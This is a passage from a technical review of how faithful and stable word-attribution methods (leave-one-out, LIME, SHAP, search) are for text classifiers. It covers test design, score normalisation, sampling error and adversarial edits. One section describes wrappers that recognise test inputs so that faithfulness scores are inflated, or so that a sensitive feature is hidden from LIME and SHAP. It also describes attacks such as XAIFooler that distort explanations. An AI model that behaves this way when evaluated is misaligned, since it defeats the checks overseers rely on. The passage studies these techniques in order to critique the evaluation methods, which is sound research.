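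If odd fragments gave search an unfair advantage, its lead over LIME should shrink on the new models. On comprehensiveness, the lead shrinks on four of the five datasets, including BoolQ, where it falls from 20.8 points to 11.6. But it grows on SNLI, and all the BoolQ scores are lower on the new models, so as a share of local search's own score the BoolQ lead falls only from 29% to 24%. This is at most weak evidence that search had been exploiting unfamiliar text.

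Training on random fragments may also miss the fragments that a search would select. Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain on the remnants found by input reduction. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. Training on randomly shortened inputs did not make the reduced inputs longer. Hase and colleagues train on the correct label rather than for uncertainty, so the result may not apply to their method, but it is a reason to check the fragments that a search selects as well as random ones.

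### Inflating the scores

The wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built shows how much the scores can depend on a model's behaviour on fragments alone. They trained a second classifier, the case detector, to recognise whether an input is a complete text, only the top-ranked words, or the text without those words. For the two kinds of fragment, it also identifies the label that the model predicted for the full text. The wrapper then works as follows:

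- For a complete text, it returns the original model's output.
- For the top-ranked words alone, it returns a confidence of 1 in the original label.
- For the text without those words, it returns a confidence of 0 in that label.

On film reviews, the model's F1 score was 92.4 with or without the wrapper. The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing which words were highlighted in complete reviews. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, higher than LIME's 0.38 without it.

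Hsia and colleagues conclude that the tests are unsuitable as benchmarks, because trying to do well on a good benchmark should lead to real improvements. Their wrapper deliberately cheats the tests by changing the model rather than the attribution method, so it counts most strongly against a developer's claim that one model is easier to explain than another. A comparison of two methods on the same unmodified model is less affected. Still, training that rewarded high scores might teach a model similar behaviour without anyone planning it.

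This problem affects search most, because a high test score is the only evidence for its ranking. Averaging is open to a related attack that manipulates the explanations themselves. Hsia and colleagues describe a wrapper by Slack and colleagues that stops LIME and SHAP from ranking a sensitive feature first, even though the model relies on it. Such a wrapper has to recognise altered inputs, which should be harder with leave-one-out because only one word is missing.

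Training on fragments doesn't prevent all gaming either. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts and measures how often it recovers the correct label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the predicted label in the training data, and used no other information about the classifier. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time with ten words per review and 92.4% with 100 words, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews. The highlights passed the test although they described the dataset rather than the classifier. Hase and colleagues avoid this weakness by testing the same model that makes the predictions.

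### Scores from different models

Even without cheating, comprehensiveness isn't comparable between models. *Normalized AOPC* shows this with two linear models that take four features, each either present (1) or absent (0):

$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, return 1 when all four features are present. Each coefficient is the feature's true contribution, so ranking the features by coefficient gives a perfect attribution for each model. Comprehensiveness, averaged over the four removal steps, is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$. $f_2$ scores better only because it relies mainly on one feature.

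Redundancy also lowers the best possible score. If a model adds 0.7 when $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present and 0.3 when $x_3$ or $x_4$ is present, no ranking can score above 0.60. If the model instead adds each amount only when both features in the pair are present, the best ranking scores 0.925. On short Yelp reviews, the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

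The proposed correction measures where a score $C$ lies between the worst and best values that any ranking could get for the same model and text:

$$\text{normalised score}=\frac{C-C_{\min}}{C_{\max}-C_{\min}}.$$

Trying every ranking gives the exact limits for very short texts, and beam search approximates them for longer ones. A small beam is usually enough, but news articles needed a beam of 1,000. With a beam of five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes on a high-end graphics card.

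Normalising changed which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations. On the news articles, the rank correlation between the model rankings before and after normalising was only 0.25 for comprehensiveness, where 1 means the same order. The order of attribution methods within a model changed much less, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99 across all datasets and both tests. For a single text and model, that order can't change, because normalising applies the same subtraction and division to every method's score. Most comparisons between leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP on the same model therefore still hold after normalising.

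*Normalized AOPC* lists Hase and colleagues' work among eleven studies that compare raw scores across models. Scores for their ordinary models and their models trained on fragments can have different limits, so the 24-point fall doesn't by itself show that explanations became less faithful. This fits their advice against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

Because the limits come from a search, they can also depend on the model's outputs for odd fragments. In the four-word example, the ranking "superb, moving, film, the" has a comprehensiveness of 0.29. The worst possible value is 0.10 and the best is 0.36, so the normalised score is 0.73. If the output for "the moving" were 0.85 instead of 0.15, the ranking's comprehensiveness would still be 0.29, but that would now be the best possible value, so the normalised score would be 1. Normalised scores also can't show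 whether a ranking found by search is a good explanation, because a search that finds the highest comprehensiveness gets 1 by definition.

### Gentler changes to the text

Another response is to change words less drastically. In the soft tests of Zhao and Aletras, a word's score sets the probability that each number in its vector is blanked (for comprehensiveness) or kept (for sufficiency). They checked how often a real attribution scored better than a random one on each test. The average was 0.529 for soft comprehensiveness, compared with 0.394 for the standard version, and 0.462 for soft sufficiency, compared with 0.349.

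The soft tests do better on this measure, but random guessing would score 0.5 if there were no ties. Both versions count every rise in the output as zero, which probably produces many ties. The attributions came from attention and gradients, so the results don't show whether soft tests would be fairer to leave-one-out, averaging or search. A vector with most of its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word, so it may also be unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

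*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses small changes to compute the attribution itself. It looks for the largest amount of random noise that each token's vector can take without changing the predicted next word. It then adds the smallest of these amounts to one token at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted word falls. Like leave-one-out, this gives a single-context score, but the method adds noise to the token instead of removing it. It requires access to the token vectors, which a model behind a paid interface doesn't usually provide.

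On six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, Noiser did much better than LIME and occlusion. When the models had to complete factual sentences, its average faithfulness score was 1.81, compared with 0.46 for occlusion and 0.44 for LIME. These scores are logarithms of the ratio to a random attribution. But Ghasemi Madani and colleagues measured faithfulness with the soft tests, which alter word vectors, as Noiser does. Noiser may therefore have the kind of advantage that input marginalization had when the test used BERT to replace words. In another of the three tasks, eight of the nine competing methods have the same scores, to four decimal places, for two different Gemma models, which looks like a copying error.

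Keeping the prediction unchanged also doesn't guarantee that an input is familiar. The question-answering model kept its prediction when the question was only "did".

### Models that accept masks

Some tests avoid unfamiliar text by changing the model. Pham and colleagues removed the top-ranked words from the training texts and retrained, so the new model had learned from shortened texts. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) object that retraining takes a lot of computation and that the test measures a different model from the one in use. They object similarly to tests with planted words, where the correct answer is known. Earlier work with such tests found that faithfulness depends on the model and the task, so a method that finds planted words may still fail on the model someone wants to explain.

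Madsen and colleagues instead train the model from the start to handle missing words, then use the same model for predictions and tests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on batches in which half the texts were complete and the other half had a random share of tokens masked, anywhere from none to all. Performance on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets. When they masked every token, ordinarily fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while the models fine-tuned with masking about matched it.

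They also checked the masked texts that the attribution methods produced, since masking the most important words differs from masking random ones. A statistical test compared each model's internal representations of these texts with its representations of randomly masked texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently. Passing means that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the texts are in-distribution.

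On these models, Madsen and colleagues measured how much more performance fell when they masked the top-ranked tokens than when they masked random ones. On SST-2, the difference was 56.4 for beam search, 51.6 for leave-one-out and 31.8 for Integrated Gradients. The gap between search and leave-one-out is small partly because they recalculated the scores each time they masked more of the text. In the four-word example, "moving" scores 0.05 at first but 0.35 once "superb" is removed, so recalculation corrects much of the error that saturation causes in leave-one-out.

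Madsen and colleagues didn't include LIME or Shapley values in the comparison, so it doesn't show whether averaging would do as well. They also didn't compare mask training with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid on ordinarily fine-tuned models. Their claim that mask training makes attributions more faithful therefore rests mainly on the argument that the model has already seen masks in training. Averaging and search should benefit most from mask training, since they rely on texts with many masks.

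*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to a model's initial training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The company reports that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

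They divide faithfulness into two conditions. Validity means that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs, and agreement means that the scores correctly predict how those alterations change the model's output. Training with masks provides validity but can't ensure agreement. If the invented classifier had learned from masked texts and returned the same outputs as before, its leave-one-out scores would still understate the effect of removing "superb" and "moving" together.

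## How many samples an average needs before its ranking settles

An averaging method runs the classifier on only a random selection of a text's fragments, so its scores change with the random seed. Even a small change can swap the ranks of two words with similar averages. Training the classifier on masked texts means that fragments resemble its training data, but it doesn't remove this variation.

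### Why the error shrinks slowly

In the four-word example, "moving" leads "film" by 0.083 in Shapley value. Permutation sampling estimates this lead by adding the words in random orders. In any single order, the lead takes one of four values:

| Contribution of "moving" minus contribution of "film" | Number of orders (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| +0.35 | 9 |
| +0.05 | 12 |
| −0.35 | 2 |
| −1.05 | 1 |

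The extreme case is the order the, moving, film, superb. There "moving" lowers the output by 0.35 and "film" then raises it by 0.70.

The mean of the four values, weighted by the number of orders, is 0.083, and the mean of their squares is 0.1033. The variance is therefore 0.1033 − 0.083² = 0.0964, and the standard deviation is its square root, 0.31. This is nearly four times the lead of 0.083, so a single order is very weak evidence of which word ranks higher.

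Averaging several orders helps because their errors partly cancel. The variances of independent draws add, so the sum of $m$ draws has $m$ times the variance $\sigma^2$ of a single draw. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$. The average therefore has variance $\sigma^2/m$ and standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

For the lead of 0.083 to equal two standard errors, we need

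$$m=\left(\frac{2\times 0.310}{0.0833}\right)^2\approx 56.$$

With 14 orders, the lead over "film" is only one standard error, so "film" comes out ahead in about one run in six. With 56 orders, this still happens in about 3% of runs.

By the same calculation, ranking "superb" above "moving" takes 19 orders, and ranking "film" above "the" takes 32. The whole ranking therefore settles only when the closest pair does. No number of samples will settle the order of words whose averages are exactly equal, like the three interchangeable adjectives in "great, superb and beautiful".

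Sampling is unnecessary for a text this short, because its full table has only 16 entries. But for a 19-word sentence with a similar gap and spread, 56 orders would take about 1,000 runs of the model, far fewer than the full table would need.

### Agreement between seeds on real texts

Yang and colleagues measured run-to-run stability for two BERT classifiers, one for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and one for whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. They explained samples of 500 texts with five random seeds and compared every pair of runs. The table gives the average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the average number of top-five tokens that two runs shared.

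| Method and sample size | Yelp: correlation | Shared top-five tokens | Seconds per text | MNLI: correlation | Shared top-five tokens | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 fragments | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 fragments | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 fragments | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 fragments | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
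| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

Yang and colleagues list 25, 200 and 2,000 as typical sample sizes in earlier work. With 200 fragments, two explanations of the same Yelp review shared only about one of their top five tokens. Someone who saw a single run could not tell that another seed would highlight mostly different words.

Sample counts are not comparable between KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, which seems to do far better with only 25 samples. A KernelSHAP sample is one fragment of the text and takes one run of the model, whereas a permutation sample is one order of the tokens and takes nearly as many runs as the text has tokens. For a 120-token review, 25 orders take about 3,000 runs. Running time is a fairer comparison, and on Yelp permutation sampling took about 50% longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 fragments.

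The advantage of permutation sampling also depends on the measure. On Yelp, it ranked the words across the whole text more consistently, but KernelSHAP with 8,000 fragments agreed slightly better on the top five. On MNLI, KernelSHAP was slightly ahead on correlation too, and took less time. These results don't favour permutation sampling for a reader who sees only a few highlighted words.

### Longer texts

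Yang and colleagues found that rankings were less stable for longer texts on both datasets, with a marked decline in stability by a length of 20 tokens. They attribute this to single words and short phrases that can change the label. A longer text contains many more possible phrases, and a random fragment is unlikely to include all the ones that matter, so the outputs vary widely from fragment to fragment.

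Crowding among the scores probably contributes as well. Shapley values add up to the difference between two probabilities, so their total can't exceed 1 however long the text is. When more words share the same total, the gaps between their scores tend to shrink. By the square-root rule, a gap half as wide needs four times as many orders if the spread stays the same. Each order also takes more runs in a longer text.

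### Why a small squared error can be misleading

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between two sets of scores, is a common way to compare them. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 fragments had an error between seeds of 0.00 to two decimal places, but a rank correlation of only 0.04. On MNLI, the error was 0.01 with both 25 and 8,000 fragments, while the rank correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.76.

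Most words in a long text have scores near zero, so small errors can change their ranking. If one run gives two words 0.02 and 0.01 and another gives them 0.01 and 0.02, the mean squared error is only 0.0001, but the order has reversed.

The error can also rise while the ranking improves. On Yelp, the error was far higher with 200 fragments (0.82) than with 25, even though the correlation had gone up. This is probably because the regression fits one coefficient per token, and 200 fragments barely determine the coefficients of a review with nearly 200 tokens. Small differences between samples can then produce huge coefficients of opposite sign. Comparing the ranks or the top words directly is therefore a better test of whether the highlighted words are reproducible.

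*Statistical stability indices for LIME* makes a similar distinction. One of its indices measures how often repeated explanations select the same variables, and the other measures whether those variables get statistically equal coefficients. LIME can do well on the first and badly on the second if it keeps choosing the same words but gives them different scores.

### LIME at different sample sizes

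*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* compared LIME's default explanations with those from smaller and larger samples of altered texts, using BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) as classifiers. The average similarity was 82.0% and 84.0% on two of the three datasets, and 71.5% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. Explanations generally differed more for longer documents. With fewer than about 4,000 altered texts, small changes in the sample size gave clearly different explanations of IMDB reviews.

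These figures aren't directly comparable with those for KernelSHAP, because the experiment varied the sample size rather than only the seed, and used a different similarity measure. The experiment also didn't identify the cause of the instability. Sampling noise is a likely explanation, since Mardaoui and Garreau showed that LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the sample grows. Keeping only a few words can add to the instability, because a tiny change in a coefficient can move a word in or out of the explanation.

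### Pairing opposite fragments

The remedy that takes the least compute is to choose samples whose errors cancel. Paired sampling does this by also running the model on the complement of each fragment. Permutation sampling can do the same by following each order with its reverse.

Suppose the invented classifier had no odd output for "the moving". "Moving" would then contribute 0.35 whenever it was added before "superb" and 0.05 whenever it was added after. Any order and its reverse include one case of each, so averaging a single such pair would give 0.20, the exact Shapley value.

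*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why this works more generally. Ordinary KernelSHAP fits one term per word, and PolySHAP adds terms for words that act together. The paper proves that KernelSHAP with paired fragments gives exactly the same estimates as a fit with a term for every pair of words. Pairing therefore removes the need to fit the pair terms directly, which would take more fragments than there are terms, or over 7,000 for a 120-word text.

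On four tabular datasets, Covert and Lee found that ordinary KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples as paired KernelSHAP to reach the same accuracy, with an average of about nine. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits KernelSHAP and illustrates this with a small example in which estimates from 256 samples were very accurate on average.

For other estimators, the benefit depends on the model. Covert and Lee could guarantee an improvement for their unbiased version only under a condition on the model's outputs, and *Adalina* (2026) derives an exact condition under which pairing reduces the mean squared error of its own method. In the four-word example, with the odd output for "the moving" restored, pairing an order with its reverse barely reduces the variance of the estimated lead of "moving" over "film", from 0.0482 for two independent orders to 0.0476. The odd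 output depends on all four words at once, so pairing doesn't cancel its effect.

### Correcting the estimate with a simpler model

Control variates use a second model whose exact Shapley values are easy to calculate. One runs the same fragments through both models. If the sample gives a word 0.24 in the simple model and the exact value is 0.20, the sample was probably too generous to that word in the real model as well. The corrected estimate is

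$$\hat\phi_{\text{corrected}}=\hat\phi_{\text{model}}-c\,(\hat\phi_{\text{simple}}-\phi_{\text{simple}}),$$

where $c$ sets how much of the error to subtract. With the best choice of $c$, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its original size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, which is equivalent to taking about five times as many samples.

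*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2023) builds the simple model from the real model's gradients, or from measured differences in its output when gradients aren't available. In tests on five tabular datasets, the change in variance for neural networks ranged from a 1% increase to a 92% reduction, depending on the dataset and the version of the method. For random forests, the largest reduction was 56%. The extra computation is small in most cases.

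A suitable simple model is harder to find for word deletion. A plain sum of word scores would not help with permutation sampling, because each word would contribute the same amount in every order. The simple model's estimates would then have no sampling error, so they could not be used to correct the error in the estimates for the classifier. The simple model has to include interactions between words and still resemble the classifier's behaviour on text with words deleted.

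### Stopping when the ranking is clear

A fixed sample size wastes model runs on easy texts and is too small for hard ones. Adaptive methods keep sampling until the result is precise enough. Covert and Lee stop when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. Since the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of samples, they can forecast early on how many more samples they will need.

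This rule controls the accuracy of the scores rather than their ranking. In the four-word example, permutation sampling would need about 3,200 orders to satisfy it, although 56 are enough to separate the closest pair fairly reliably. In a 120-word text, the rule may be too lenient, because the average gap between neighbouring scores is less than 1% of the full distance.

*S-LIME* tests the order directly. LIME can build its explanation one feature at a time, each time adding the feature most strongly correlated with what the explanation doesn't yet account for. At each step, S-LIME calculates whether the top candidate would probably beat the runner-up again with fresh samples. If the answer is unclear, it estimates how many samples would settle it and starts again with that number. For example, if the test needs a lead of 1.645 standard errors and the current lead is 0.8, a sample of 1,000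 has to grow by a factor of (1.645/0.8)², to about 4,200.

S-LIME's largest test used a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 hospital measurements. Overlap between the top five features of two runs was measured as the number of shared features divided by the number that either run selected. Over 20 repetitions for one patient, the average overlap rose from 0.26 with LIME to 1.0 with S-LIME. For another patient, it rose from 0.18 to 0.78. But LIME used 1,000 samples, while S-LIME could use up to 100,000. Most of the gain presumably came from the extra samples, which the adaptive rule draws only where the order is in doubt. Without the upper limit, near-ties would keep the program running indefinitely.

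Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, point out that a program which checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first significant one will exceed its stated error rate, because each check is another chance to find significance by luck. They use a sequential test designed for repeated checks. With both of its error rates set to 10%, the test accepts an order only when the data favour it by a likelihood ratio of at least nine. The program can also stop once the top few features are clear and leave the rest unsettled, which suits an explanation that displays only a few words.

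Any such rule can fail when an effect is rare. "Film" contributes something in only 2 of the 24 possible orders. About 42% of runs with ten orders include neither of those two, so "film" wrongly gets a score of zero with an estimated standard error of zero. A minimum sample size reduces this risk. With 56 orders, the chance of missing both is below 1%.

### Predicting the scores with a trained model

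Yang and colleagues propose doing the sampling once, in advance. They compute Shapley values for many texts with 25 orders each, then train a BERT model to predict the values from the text alone. Explaining a new text then takes less than 50 milliseconds and requires no further runs of the classifier. The predictor makes no random draws, so it always returns the same scores for the same text.

They compared its rankings with those from permutation sampling:

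| Method | Yelp: correlation with reference | MNLI: correlation with reference |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 fragments | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 fragments | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 fragments | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Trained predictor | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Permutation sampling, new seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On Yelp, the predictor falls between KernelSHAP with 2,000 fragments and KernelSHAP with 8,000, which is impressive for its speed. On MNLI, it is only a little better than KernelSHAP with 200 fragments. The reference scores are themselves estimates, so even exact Shapley values would not correlate perfectly with them.

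About 5,000 training texts were enough for good performance on Yelp. Computing their reference scores takes 184 seconds per text, or about 255 hours in total on one graphics card, and has to be repeated for each new classifier. The computation is worthwhile for a system that has to explain many thousands of decisions, but not for an audit of a few hundred.

The predictor gives the same scores on every run, so repeating an explanation won't reveal errors such as underrating a rare word. Training also introduces some randomness. When Yang and colleagues retrained the predictor on the same data with other seeds, the rankings correlated at only 0.77 on MNLI and 0.76 on Yelp.

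Starting from the predicted scores and adding a few random orders for the text is a partial safeguard. With two orders, this raised the correlation on Yelp to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orders alone. With five orders, the correlation was 0.71 compared with 0.69. The added orders bring back some sampling noise, but they also adjust the prediction to reflect the classifier's actual behaviour on the text.

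### Noise in comparisons between methods

Leave-one-out and beam search have none of this noise because they make the same runs every time. Parallel Local Search starts from random sets of words, so its result can depend on the seed. Its test scores on the short SST-2 texts were close to the best possible, so they can't vary much there, although different sets of words may score almost equally well. On longer texts, it may stop at a different set for each seed.

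An average over too few samples can score worse on a faithfulness test because of noise alone. Yang and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens and measured how far the classifiers' accuracy fell. KernelSHAP with 200 fragments did worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000, although all three estimate the same Shapley values. Testing on more texts measures this loss more precisely but doesn't remove it, because random errors lower the score of a good ranking on average.

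Some of search's lead over LIME on long documents may come from LIME's sampling error rather than from any weakness in averaging. Hase and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 runs per text, a sample size at which it was unstable on IMDB reviews. Their comparison is still a fair description of what each method achieves with that many runs. Sampling error can't easily explain why LIME and KernelSHAP beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness in Delaunay's comparison, because it would have hurt their results.

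Researchers can check whether an average uses enough samples for its ranking to settle by recomputing it with a new seed and then with twice as many samples. If the test score rises with the larger sample, the original comparison underrated the method.

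## Whether attributions survive small edits to the text

To test whether an attribution survives small edits, researchers change the text slightly while keeping its meaning and the model's prediction, compute the attribution again and compare the two word rankings. This differs from rerunning an averaging method with a new random seed, which changes the sampled fragments but not the original text. Some researchers edit words at random, which shows how much a typical edit affects the ranking. Others attack the explanation by searching for the edits that change the ranking most. This search estimates the worst case but doesn't show how often ordinary rewording would change the ranking substantially.

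### Comparing two rankings

Suppose someone replaces "film" with "movie" in "the superb moving film". The ranking before the edit was superb, moving, film, the. Afterwards, either the top two or the bottom two words have changed places. Three kinds of measure are common:

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k top-ranked words that the two rankings have in common. A variant, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words in both lists by the number in either.
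- Rank correlation compares each word's position in the two rankings. Spearman's version gives 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order.
- Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, calculates the overlap at every depth of the list and gives more weight to the top:

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}.$$

Here $A_{:d}$ and $B_{:d}$ are the top $d$ words of each list, and a smaller $p$ puts more weight on the first few ranks. With $p=0.5$, the four depths have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625. If the top two words swap, the overlap is 0 at depth one and 1 at the other depths, so the sum is 0.4375. Dividing by 0.9375, the sum for identical lists, gives 0.47.

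| Measure | Top two words swapped | Bottom two words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.96 |

Only top-1 overlap and RBO differ between the two cases. In all these figures, "movie" counts as the same word as "film". Without that match, the Jaccard index of the full lists would be 3/5 even if no score had changed.

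### Attacks that change the explanation

Sarpong and Commey consider it well documented that an attacker can change an attribution almost at will while barely changing the prediction. For LIME on text, the main evidence comes from *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, which introduced an attack called XAIFooler:

1. Set aside common function words and LIME's top-ranked words. Sort the rest by how much deleting each one changes the prediction.
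2. For each word in turn, find replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech.
3. Run LIME on each candidate text and keep the replacement that lowers the RBO most, provided the predicted label and the overall meaning stay the same.
4. Stop after replacing a tenth of the words, or three words in a short text.

Leaving the top-ranked words unchanged makes the test fairer, because replacing one of them changes the explanation almost by definition. The table shows the share of LIME's top words for a BERT classifier that stayed among the top words after the edits.

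| Dataset (average tokens) | Top words compared | LIME rerun without edits | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (230) | 5 | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Symptom descriptions (29) | 3 | 85% | 80% | 74% |
| Gender-bias posts (11) | 2 | 87% | 75% | 71% |

On film reviews, rerunning LIME on the same text displaced 17% of the top five words, and the attack raised that share by 11 percentage points. Some of this increase may be sampling noise, because the attack runs LIME on many candidates and keeps the most different explanation, which may differ partly by chance. A stricter baseline would rerun LIME equally often on the original text and keep the most different result.

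The edited texts also read less naturally. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to the words in a text, doubled on the film reviews and quadrupled on the symptom descriptions.

In one hateful post that already contained "thinking", the attack replaced "think" with a second "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. This is probably because LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the edit merged two features into one. A method that scores each position separately would not have this weakness.

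Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, argue that the size of the edit should count too. For a text $x$ with attribution $A(x)$, they define

$$k(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{d\big(A(\tilde x),A(x)\big)}{d_s(\tilde x,x)},$$

where $\tilde x$ ranges over nearby texts with the same predicted class. The numerator is 0 when the two sets of scores correlate perfectly and 1 when they are exact opposites. The denominator measures the difference between the texts, for instance in meaning or perplexity. A high $k$ means that a slight edit changed the attribution a lot.

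TransformerExplanationAttack first blanks each word to find the ones that affect the attribution most. It then masks those words, uses a small BERT model to generate 15 replacements for each, and keeps the replacement that changes the attribution most without changing the predicted class. In "press the delete key", it replaced "press" with "hit", and the correlation between the old and new scores fell to −0.05. An earlier attack that ignored context replaced "press" with "newspaper", which lowered the correlation only to 0.6. The ratio $k$ was 30 for "hit" and 1.1 for "newspaper".

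Across five datasets and six kinds of classifier, the new attack generally raised the estimates of $k$ by 30 to 50% when the denominator was a measure of meaning, and by 50 to 150% when it was perplexity. These ratios can be sensitive to small errors. The distance between the "press" and "hit" sentences was only about 0.02, so an error of 0.01 could double the result.

Ivankay and colleagues tested their attack on gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention, so their results don't apply to leave-one-out, LIME or search. The attack could target those methods, since it needs only predictions and attributions, but it would be slow. Replacing 15 words in a 100-word text takes about 325 attributions, or roughly 33,000 model runs for leave-one-out and 1.6 million for LIME at its default sample size.

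### How the similarity measure distorts the result

Burger, Walter and colleagues, who developed XAIFooler, later found in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) that such results depend heavily on the similarity measure. In one example, changing "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's report of heartburn produced a new LIME explanation whose similarity to the old one was 0.75 by RBO with $p=0.5$, 0.72 by the Jaccard index, 0.50 by a Spearman measure and 0.10 by a measure they call Kendall's tau.

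They then attacked LIME repeatedly, using a different measure to guide the search each time. An attack succeeded if it brought the similarity down to a set threshold. They also rescored the successful attacks with partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counted as losing a word. These are the success rates on symptom descriptions with a threshold of 50%:

| Measure | Standard version | With credit for synonyms |
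|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman | 92% | 0% |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 8% | 0% |

Depending on the measure, LIME could seem to fail almost always or almost never. The "Kendall" row is the least informative because the paper's formula counts positions that hold a different word, while Kendall's tau normally counts pairs of words that have changed order. If "the" moved from last place to first in the four-word ranking, every position would hold a different word, but three of the six pairs would keep their order. The rate of 100% therefore doesn't apply to the usual Kendall measure.

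The credit for synonyms may be too high. It comes from the similarity of word vectors with only 25 dimensions, and Burger and colleagues note that even "good" and "frog" would probably get some credit. They also rescored existing attacks without searching for new ones, and an attack designed for the corrected measure might succeed more often. The true rates for Jaccard and Spearman probably lie between the two columns. RBO with $p=0.5$ gives the same 24% in both, which suggests that some edits change the top of LIME's ranking, although this figure still includes LIME's sampling noise.

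### Ordinary edits and larger models

Zhang and colleagues tested leave-one-out without an attacker, applying six kinds of edit to reviews and news articles: swapping neighbouring letters, deleting letters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the text into German and back. Most of the edits came in three strengths, affecting 5, 10 or 20% of positions. They measured the flip rate, which is how often the top-ranked word changed.

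| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, same prediction | Top-5 overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

Most of the larger models' apparent advantage in stability comes from edits that damage the text. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and 20% for the larger models, and shuffling changed it in 69% and 22%. Synonyms and back-translation, the only edits here intended to preserve meaning, changed it in about 3% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and 2% for the larger models. Leave-one-out therefore did well on all six models by the usual definition of edit stability. The rate for back-translation is surprisingly low, since it can reword an entire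 sentence.

The gap between small and large models may also come partly from the scoring. As written, the flip rate compares the position of the top word, so deleting an earlier word would count as a flip even if the same word still scored highest. Large models often return probabilities so close to 1 that deleting any single word has no measurable effect. Zhang and colleagues break the resulting ties by choosing the leftmost word, which would often stay in first position after an edit. They repeated the analysis on cases with unchanged predictions, but to rule out ties they would need to report how often the highest score was tied.

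RoBERTa's predictions stayed the same in every case, to three decimal places, even though some edits deleted a fifth of the words. This would be unusual for a classifier that relies closely on the text. A simple explanation would be that the classifier nearly always returned the same label. If so, its attributions would be a poor guide to how useful classifiers behave.

### Whether averaging helps

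Averaging over many fragments doesn't always make an attribution less sensitive to an edit, as the four-word example shows. Suppose an editor changes "the superb moving film" to "a superb moving film", and the classifier returns 0.85 for "a moving" instead of the oddly low 0.15 it returned for "the moving". All its other outputs stay the same.

| Word | Leave-one-out, both texts | Shapley, "the" | Shapley, "a" | Search rank, "the" | Search rank, "a" |
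|---|---|---|---|---|---|
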